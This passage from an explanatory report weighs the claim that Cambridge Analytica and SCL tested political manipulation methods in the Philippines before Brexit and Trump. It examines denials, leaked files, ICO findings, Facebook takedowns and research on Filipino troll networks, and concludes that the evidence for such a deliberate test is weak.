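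Duterte's camp denied any deal. Duterte said he would have lost if he had worked with "those fools from Cambridge". His campaign treasurer, Carlos Dominguez, said through the president's spokesman that he had not paid or transacted with Cambridge Analytica. Ranada points out in *Duterte campaign team never paid for Cambridge Analytica services* that somebody outside the campaign could have paid, or the company could have donated its services. Dominguez's statement also covered only Cambridge Analytica, whereas Nix had come to Manila for SCL. Peter Laviña made a broader denial, saying the campaign "never had any foreign help". Nic Gabunada, another social media manager on the campaign, said he had never met Nix or anyone connected to SCL.

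All of them had a reason to deny it even if it was true. A 2013 elections commission resolution barred foreigners from helping any candidate, directly or indirectly, and violators faced up to six years in prison. Placido reports that the offence applies only during the campaign period, which for national posts starts 90 days before the vote. Advice given in 2015 might therefore have been legal, but it would still have embarrassed a president who presented his victory as the result of a popular movement.

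### The office that says it was not an office

SCL's website listed 12 offices worldwide. The Manila office was listed as "Istrathehiya Inc", a misspelling of Istratehiya, a political consultancy that Millan co-founded in 2012 and later chaired. When a Rappler reporter visited the address SCL gave, she found a co-working space whose receptionist said no such company was there. Istratehiya had moved from there to a residential property in another part of the capital.

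Istratehiya's president, Jed Eva III, said that SCL had approached the firm and that the two had been in touch "for some time" before Millan met Nix at the press club. He said they "exchanged notes", with SCL offering its experience of campaigns abroad and Istratehiya its knowledge of Philippine politics. *PH firm Istratehiya denies ever working with Cambridge Analytica* (Yee, 2018) quotes him as saying: "We never worked on anything, ever. We just talked." He said the firm had asked SCL to take Istratehiya's name off the website, but SCL had not done so.

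The dates are a problem because the South China Morning Post found Istratehiya listed as SCL's Manila office in a 2013 brochure, about two years before the lunch. Eva said the firms were negotiating a partnership at the time and it fell through. If so, SCL advertised the office before the two firms had agreed on a partnership. The relationship may also have been closer than Eva admits. He did not answer when Rappler asked how long the two firms had been talking, or how long they stayed in touch afterwards.

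Wylie had heard of work for a former mayor and was "pretty sure" that SCL had used its Philippine office. That belief may be based partly on the same disputed website listing.

Istratehiya is not a clear link to Duterte either. Rappler and the South China Morning Post describe Millan as a friend of Duterte's family. Eva denied this and said Millan had no part in the 2016 campaign. Eva had been an assistant secretary in the president's office under Aquino.

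### Kaiser and the Marcos request

Brittany Kaiser, formerly of Cambridge Analytica, added two claims when Ressa interviewed her in July 2020. The first was about Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., the son of the late dictator, who won the presidency in 2022. "We had a request straight from Bongbong Marcos to do a family rebranding," she told Rappler. She said some of her colleagues did not want to take the work, but Nix saw a financial opportunity and asked for a written proposal.

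Kaiser said that in such a project the company would find out what people believed about the family, work out what might change their minds, and keep running tests until opinions began to shift. In Rappler's report, she does not say that Marcos accepted a proposal, that he paid for anything or that the work began. Her account is evidence of a sales opportunity, which she was well placed to know about.

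Marcos's spokesman, Vic Rodriguez, called the report "patently fake, false, and misleading". According to *Bongbong Marcos denies tapping Cambridge Analytica for 'rebranding,' hints at legal action*, he said that Marcos had never approached the company and knew of it only from the news, and that a libel suit was "on the table". Rappler had found in 2019 that a large network of anonymously run Facebook pages was improving the family's image, and that new pages were created at a faster rate in 2014. This finding shows that the Marcoses had online help, but it doesn't connect the pages to Cambridge Analytica.

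Kaiser also claimed that before the 2016 election Nix had met "many candidates" and "solidified a partnership" with a top Philippine political consultancy, which would help with campaigns the company was planning. She introduced this with "From what I understand", and Rappler's report does not name the consultancy. Eva contradicts her if she meant Istratehiya, and nobody has identified another firm.

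### Boasts and fronts

SCL's work in Indonesia is a reason to distrust its advertising. In June 2000 the company's head, Nigel Oakes, met the family of President Abdurrahman Wahid, who was losing support, and soon afterwards opened a media centre in Jakarta. *Old Etonian smoothie fails to buff Indonesian leader's image* (Lloyd Parry, 2000) describes 25 computers, 16 flat-screen monitors and a one-way mirror through which influential visitors could watch the staff. It monitored the news, produced some television messages and held a seminar. One Indonesian visitor compared the centre to "a movie set to impress the clients".

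SCL claimed far more in its later advertising. The web page on which it claimed to have won a Philippine election also listed Wahid's victory in 1999. In the documents from about 2013, Quartz found claims that SCL had managed the campaign of Wahid's party, after calming student unrest and convincing his predecessor, B. J. Habibie, to step down. But Lloyd Parry reported at the time that Habibie had turned Oakes down. *PR man quits after scrutiny* (Mann, 2000) dates Wahid's first meeting with Oakes to June 2000, months after Wahid took office. If those reports are right, SCL listed its claimed Philippine win alongside an election it had not worked on.

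Still, SCL did have a paying client in Indonesia, and reports of the fee range from $300,000 to $2 million. The Philippine entries could likewise be inflated accounts of smaller work, such as a poll or advice to a candidate.

The Jakarta centre is also evidence that SCL hid its work. Mann reported that the centre posed as an independent monitoring agency and broadcast its messages in the name of a "Foundation of Independent Journalists". When the press exposed the centre, Oakes shut it. "You don't want a higher profile than your client," he said. Sources in Wahid's secretariat told Lloyd Parry they had learned of the contract from a newspaper. A campaign manager such as Abad could have been equally unaware of a small job that a relative or donor had arranged.

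Wylie described the same approach to Ressa. He told Rappler that SCL worked through local partners and front companies and left once an election was over. This could explain why nobody has found a Philippine contract, but there may never have been one. Istratehiya would have been a strange choice of front company, since SCL advertised the connection on its own website.

Leaked files would be better evidence, and Kaiser had more than 100,000 documents in her emails and on her hard drives. In January 2020 an anonymous Twitter account began publishing some of this material. Rappler reported that the first releases dealt with Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil, followed by files labelled Iran and Bolton. Privacy International's *The Hindsight Files 2020* adds Ghana. None of these sets was about the Philippines. If there was a written proposal for Marcos, it might well be among Kaiser's papers, but Rappler's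 report of her interview six months later cites no document.

No Philippine contract, payment record or internal file appears to have come out since. Duterte's trial does not seem to have produced one either, judging by the sentence Cuda quotes from Ressa and the testimony Apacible reports.

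## Were methods tested in the Philippines later used in the West?

Nobody has produced a case in which people tested a method of manipulation in the Philippines and then used it in the West. Such a case would need a named method, evidence that somebody tried it on Filipinos first, and evidence that the same people later used it elsewhere. Cambridge Analytica's Facebook profiling does not qualify, because the company aimed it at Americans before Duterte's election. A broader version of Ressa's claim is only that political manipulation on Facebook appeared in the Philippines before the West noticed it. That version has much better support, and it could be true even if nobody planned a trial.

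### The order of events

SCL was preparing tools for American campaigns about two years before Filipinos elected Duterte.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | SCL commissions campaign software for the US midterm elections |
| June 2014 | SCL signs its contract with GSR |
| Autumn 2014 | GSR delivers its first data on US voters |
| May 2015 | Nix speaks in Manila |
| 9 May 2016 | Duterte wins the Philippine presidency |
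| 23 June 2016 | Britain votes to leave the European Union |
| July 2016 | Duterte's online network begins attacking critics of the drug war |
| October 2016 | Rappler publishes its series on online propaganda |
| 8 November 2016 | Trump wins the US presidency |

SCL hired AggregateIQ (AIQ), a Canadian company, to build the 2014 software, called Ripon. According to the ICO, Ripon was a tool for ordinary campaign work, such as canvassing door to door, by telephone and by email. In October 2014 AIQ also placed online advertisements, some on Facebook, for SCL's clients. It did similar software work for SCL during the American presidential primaries of 2015 and 2016.

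So SCL had already held data on American voters for months when Nix recommended psychographic profiling to his audience in Manila. If the method reached the Philippines at all, it probably came from the United States. Some American campaign methods did reach the country. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?*, three Facebook employees spent a week training Philippine candidates in January 2016. They showed Duterte's team a live video of Barack Obama preparing for a speech to Congress, which had drawn more views than a video of the speech itself.

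The timing would still have allowed SCL to try profiling on Filipinos in 2015 or early 2016 and use the results to improve its work for Trump, but nobody has described such a trial. The closest account is from Pompee La Viña, who said he was "barely experimenting" with psychographics and had not learned it from Nix.

### SCL's older methods

A transfer is easier to imagine for the message research that SCL sold before it had any Facebook data. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher who interviewed the company's staff, writes in *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence* that SCL's founder, Nigel Oakes, thought the newer data techniques were "very powerful" but still in their "infancy". She told the British committee that Oakes saw the real value in the social science behind all of SCL's work.

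SCL's "man of action" brochure, which describes choosing a candidate's image according to voters' answers, dates from about 2013, so the work it advertises would have come before the American campaigns. Brittany Kaiser described a partly similar offer from Cambridge Analytica to the Republicans. She told Briant that the Republicans had used data to divide voters into groups but had then guessed what each group wanted to hear. Cambridge Analytica's selling point was that its models could also help choose the message.

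The resemblance is too general to show that SCL learned the method in the Philippines. Oakes was selling emotional persuasion long before the brochure, and told an interviewer in 1992, "We use the same techniques as Aristotle and Hitler." SCL also claimed election work going back to 1999, and Briant writes that early contracts from the "war on terror" helped build the business. SCL could have developed its methods through this other work.

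An internal report on how well a Philippine campaign had worked, together with a later American or British plan that drew on it, would be good evidence of a transfer. No such documents are known. The ICO might have missed any that exist, since it concentrated on Kogan's data.

### Did the profiling work?

The ICO found that SCL's data methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", which leaves little that the company could have invented in the Philippines or anywhere else. SCL's staff downloaded free software libraries containing standard algorithms, then tried different combinations to find the ones that made the most accurate predictions on a given set of data. They did this testing on a computer, and the political data the ICO describes was mainly about Americans.

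The predictions were probably not very good. The models had some success with the people whose data SCL had used to build them, but the ICO thought they were likely to be much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some SCL staff doubted the results and worried about the gap between what the company said in public and what it could do. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

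A campaign may correctly predict that a voter is anxious without knowing whether an advertisement written for anxious people will change that person's vote. The ICO could not determine which of GSR's data, if any, SCL had used in a particular part of a campaign, so it could not measure any effect on voters.

The company's executives gave different accounts of how much they had used personality profiling. Briant reports that Nix first said Cambridge Analytica had used it for Trump, then said it had done so only for Trump's rival Ted Cruz and for foreign and commercial clients. Another executive, Molly Schweikert, also denied using the personality test in the presidential election. Kaiser said that the data had gone into everything, though "not to the extent that I think some people had prophesized". The ICO found signs that SCL had applied similar models to data from the Republican National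 Committee, which makes the denials harder to fully accept. Oakes told Briant, "You can forget all the micro-targeting," and said Trump won because he had been willing to say what people wanted to hear.

All this counts against the idea that SCL perfected a powerful method on Filipinos. It does not rule out that SCL tested its methods there, since a company can test a method that works badly and still sell it.

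### Brexit

When Ressa put her claim to Wylie, she included Brexit as well as Trump. The ICO found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The same letter says Cambridge Analytica appeared to have done "a limited amount of work" for Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group, by analysing UKIP's membership data. The two passages don't quite agree, but neither describes Facebook profiling. Investigators also found signs that SCL and GSR had intended in 2014 to target British voters in the same way as Americans, but the companies do not appear to have gone ahead.

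AIQ is a more substantial link between SCL and Brexit. It worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, and for three other pro-Brexit groups. Vote Leave gave AIQ personal data, which AIQ used to build "lookalike audiences", groups of Facebook users who resemble the people on a campaign's list. Facebook offered this as a standard service. AIQ had worked on SCL's campaigns before it worked on Brexit, so it could have carried methods from one to the other. But the ICO describes AIQ working only on American projects for SCL, and the letter does not connect AIQ to the Philippines.

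Critics thought the ICO had closed the matter too easily. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) complained that the letter was a narrow reply to Parliament's questions instead of the full report the ICO had promised. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP who had sat on the sub-committee waiting for that report, objected that the ICO had accepted AIQ's word that an apparent overlap between two campaigns' audiences was an administrative error and that a firewall had kept their data apart. He also noted that Canada's privacy regulator had been much more critical of AIQ, finding that it lacked adequate consent to pass Vote Leave's data to Facebook for some kinds of targeting.

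These objections to the ICO's treatment of AIQ and the Leave campaigns are reasonable, but they are not evidence that anyone brought a method from the Philippines. Lucas himself wrote that informed inquirers had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. He was wrong, because Briant had told the British committee that whistleblowers had revealed the company's involvement in Brexit. Lucas also wrote that the ICO had "confirmed" the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump, but the letter says only that investigators suspected it.

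### "Patient zero"

The evidence for the broader claim starts with Rappler's own reporting. In early October 2016, a month before Trump's victory, Rappler published a three-part series about political propaganda on social media, which included Ressa's article "Propaganda War: Weaponizing the Internet".

One of the incidents behind it involved a Rappler story. In September a bomb killed 14 people at a night market in Davao, and Duterte declared a state of emergency. That weekend, the most-read item on Rappler was a six-month-old report about a man caught with a bomb in the same city. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that pro-Duterte Facebook pages were sharing it and that people were commenting on it as if it justified the emergency. The story was true but unrelated to the market bombing. "I caught it in real time," Ressa said in The Intercept's *If This Can Happen to Maria, Then This Can Happen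 to You*.

Ressa wrote in Time that she received an average of 90 hate messages an hour for a month after the series appeared. Rappler lost about 52,000 Facebook followers, or 1 percent, because of a campaign to unfollow it. Her staff then built a database of more than 12 million accounts that had created or spread pro-Duterte messages or fake news, though Ressa did not know how many of the accounts were fake.

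The series is good evidence that Filipinos recognised the problem early, but the dates make it weaker evidence that the Philippines supplied the model for Brexit. In a speech published by the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, Ressa said the use of social media during Duterte's election campaign "still seemed homegrown", but the attacks that began in July were "not homegrown". A chapter in the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders* also dates the weaponising of the campaign's networks to after Duterte's inauguration on 30 June, which was a week after Britain's Brexit vote.

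The campaign itself had used some deceptive methods before then. Its volunteers spread messages through real and fake accounts, and in March 2016 one of its Facebook pages posted a false endorsement from Pope Francis. These are the methods that could have been a model for Brexit, but Ressa herself considered the methods of that period homegrown.

Ressa has also said that Facebook "admitted" the Philippines was "patient zero" in the fight against disinformation. The phrase comes from Katie Harbath, then Facebook's public policy director for global elections, who used it in her 2018 talk "Protecting Election Integrity on Facebook" at the 360/OS conference in Berlin. BuzzFeed News' *The Philippines Was A Test Of Facebook’s New Approach To Countering Disinformation* quotes her as calling Duterte's win "the beginning", since the Brexit vote and Trump's nomination came after it.

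Harbath was well placed to know when Facebook became aware of the problem. She later gave the date of the Philippine election as the day she "started to reckon with the downsides of the internet", according to National Geographic's *In this country, social media is successfully rewriting an autocratic past*. But in her Berlin remark she put the elections in order without saying that one caused another or that anyone had run an experiment. In medicine, patient zero is the first known case in an outbreak, whether or not someone infected that person on purpose.

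The "patient zero" label may also mislead readers about where the problem began. *Curing “Patient Zero”* (2021) argues that the label hides a longer history of economic and political inequality, which allowed disinformation to spread in the Philippines. The use of paid commenters posing as ordinary citizens did not start in the Philippines either. Before Duterte ran for president, scholars had already described China's "fifty-cent army", people the state paid to praise it online.

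### The networks Facebook removed

Facebook later confirmed that people close to Duterte had run fake accounts. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines*, Gleicher (2019) announced that Facebook had removed 200 pages, groups and accounts that it linked to Nic Gabunada, one of Duterte's social media managers in 2016. About 3.6 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. The network had spent around $59,000 on advertisements, starting in January 2014, and mixed political posts with lighter ones. The announcement does not describe what the network did during the 2016 election or mention a foreign consultant.

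In September 2020 Facebook removed two more networks. Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, linked one to the Philippine military and police. It targeted a domestic audience with criticism of communists, young activists and the opposition. The other network came from China. It is the closest match to a transfer of methods to the West, because the same operators worked on the Philippines and later on the United States.

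Facebook shared the Chinese accounts with Graphika, a company that studies online networks. In *Operation Naval Gazing*, Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud (2020) found that the operation began in late 2016 with posts about Taiwan. It turned to the Philippines in early 2018, supporting Duterte and Chinese influence in the region, and began running fake American accounts in 2019 and 2020. Some supported Trump, while others supported Joe Biden or Pete Buttigieg.

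The Philippine part was by far the most successful, according to Rappler (2020). Two pages about the country attracted around 57,000 and 40,000 followers. The American part barely functioned. A group for Buttigieg's supporters had two members, both run by the operation, and a page criticising Trump had no followers.

The operators targeted Filipinos before Americans, but there is no sign that they were using the Philippines to test methods for use in the United States. They had started with Taiwan, and China had its own reasons to influence Filipinos, especially over the South China Sea. The American accounts also came years after Brexit and Trump's first victory, so they cannot support the claim that Philippine methods helped cause either.

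Ressa also wrote in Time that another network, which Facebook removed in January 2019, had a link to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for its fake American accounts. If she was right, that would be evidence that a foreign organisation other than SCL was involved in Philippine disinformation.

Foreign operators may be interested in the Philippines for its own sake. DFRLab, a research group that tracks influence operations, reports in *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) that separate Chinese and Filipino operations were commenting on the same Philippine pages, including those of a labour organisation and a student league. DFRLab called this overlap rare because Chinese and Filipino networks had previously had different targets.

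### Local professionals and real supporters

Filipinos had the skills to run these campaigns without SCL. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), Ong and Cabañes spent 12 months interviewing 20 people who did this work and observing more than 20 Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts. Some informants gave them the passwords to fake accounts.

The two researchers found a hierarchy led by advertising and public relations executives, who worked for ordinary consumer brands and took political work on the side. The executives hired anonymous influencers, with 50,000 to two million followers each, to turn the strategy into jokes, memes and hashtags. Below the influencers, operators of fake accounts posted prepared material and liked and shared it to meet a daily quota. The researchers wrote in Rappler that the aim was to make a candidate look popular enough for real supporters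 to join in.

Ong writes in *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines* that the industry's strategists had tested many of their techniques on shoppers, in marketing shampoo and soft drinks, before using them for politicians, including some outside Duterte's side. He disagrees with explanations that blame new technology, foreign interference or exceptionally bad leaders, and cites Ressa's 2016 article as an example of them.

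Twenty interviews cannot rule out that a foreign consultant was involved somewhere. Ong and Cabañes found their first informants through personal contacts in advertising, and those informants introduced them to others, so they might have missed an operation run from outside that circle. But they do explain how the networks could have developed without SCL.

Many of Duterte's online supporters were also genuine. Political scientists collected more than 20 million posts, comments and reactions from the five main candidates' official Facebook pages, covering the campaign from February to May 2016, and examined a random sample of 39,942 comments. Duterte's page carried only 73 posts, compared with 509 on Jejomar Binay's and 244 on Grace Poe's, and no replies to supporters. Yet his posts drew reactions from an average of more than 400,000 people each, at least 100,000 more than any rival's, and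 his following grew by 99 percent.

Paid accounts could have produced some of that activity, so the researchers also surveyed 621 Filipino internet users in August 2017. Duterte's supporters had decided earlier than other voters and were more likely to have attended rallies. About 84 percent of them had posted something positive about him on Facebook, while about half of Binay's supporters had done the same for Binay.

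The survey is limited because it took place more than a year after the election, when Duterte was very popular, and its respondents were not representative of all Filipinos. The Facebook data covered official pages, while much of the manipulation took place elsewhere. Gabunada acknowledged spending part of the campaign's budget on influencers. Duterte's best-known online supporter was the dancer Mocha Uson, whose videos about him reached about six times as many people as the videos on his own page. She had begun promoting him on her own initiative and joined his media team only in the last month. Real enthusiasm and organised deception probably strengthened each other.

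The best evidence that methods spread comes from within the Philippines. For the 2019 midterm elections, Ong and two colleagues monitored social media and interviewed about 20 consultants and digital workers. According to BuzzFeed News, they found that opposition politicians who had condemned Duterte's tactics were now using some of them. Campaigns had also moved towards smaller influencers and private groups, where Facebook's moderators and fact-checkers were less likely to notice them.

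Some researchers worried that Filipino professionals, who spoke English and already did outsourced work for Western companies, would sell their disinformation services abroad. Camille François of Graphika said their work was "what disinformation will look like in the U.S. in 2020". Such sales would have brought methods from the Philippines to the West, but François was making a prediction, three years after the elections that Ressa's claim is meant to explain.
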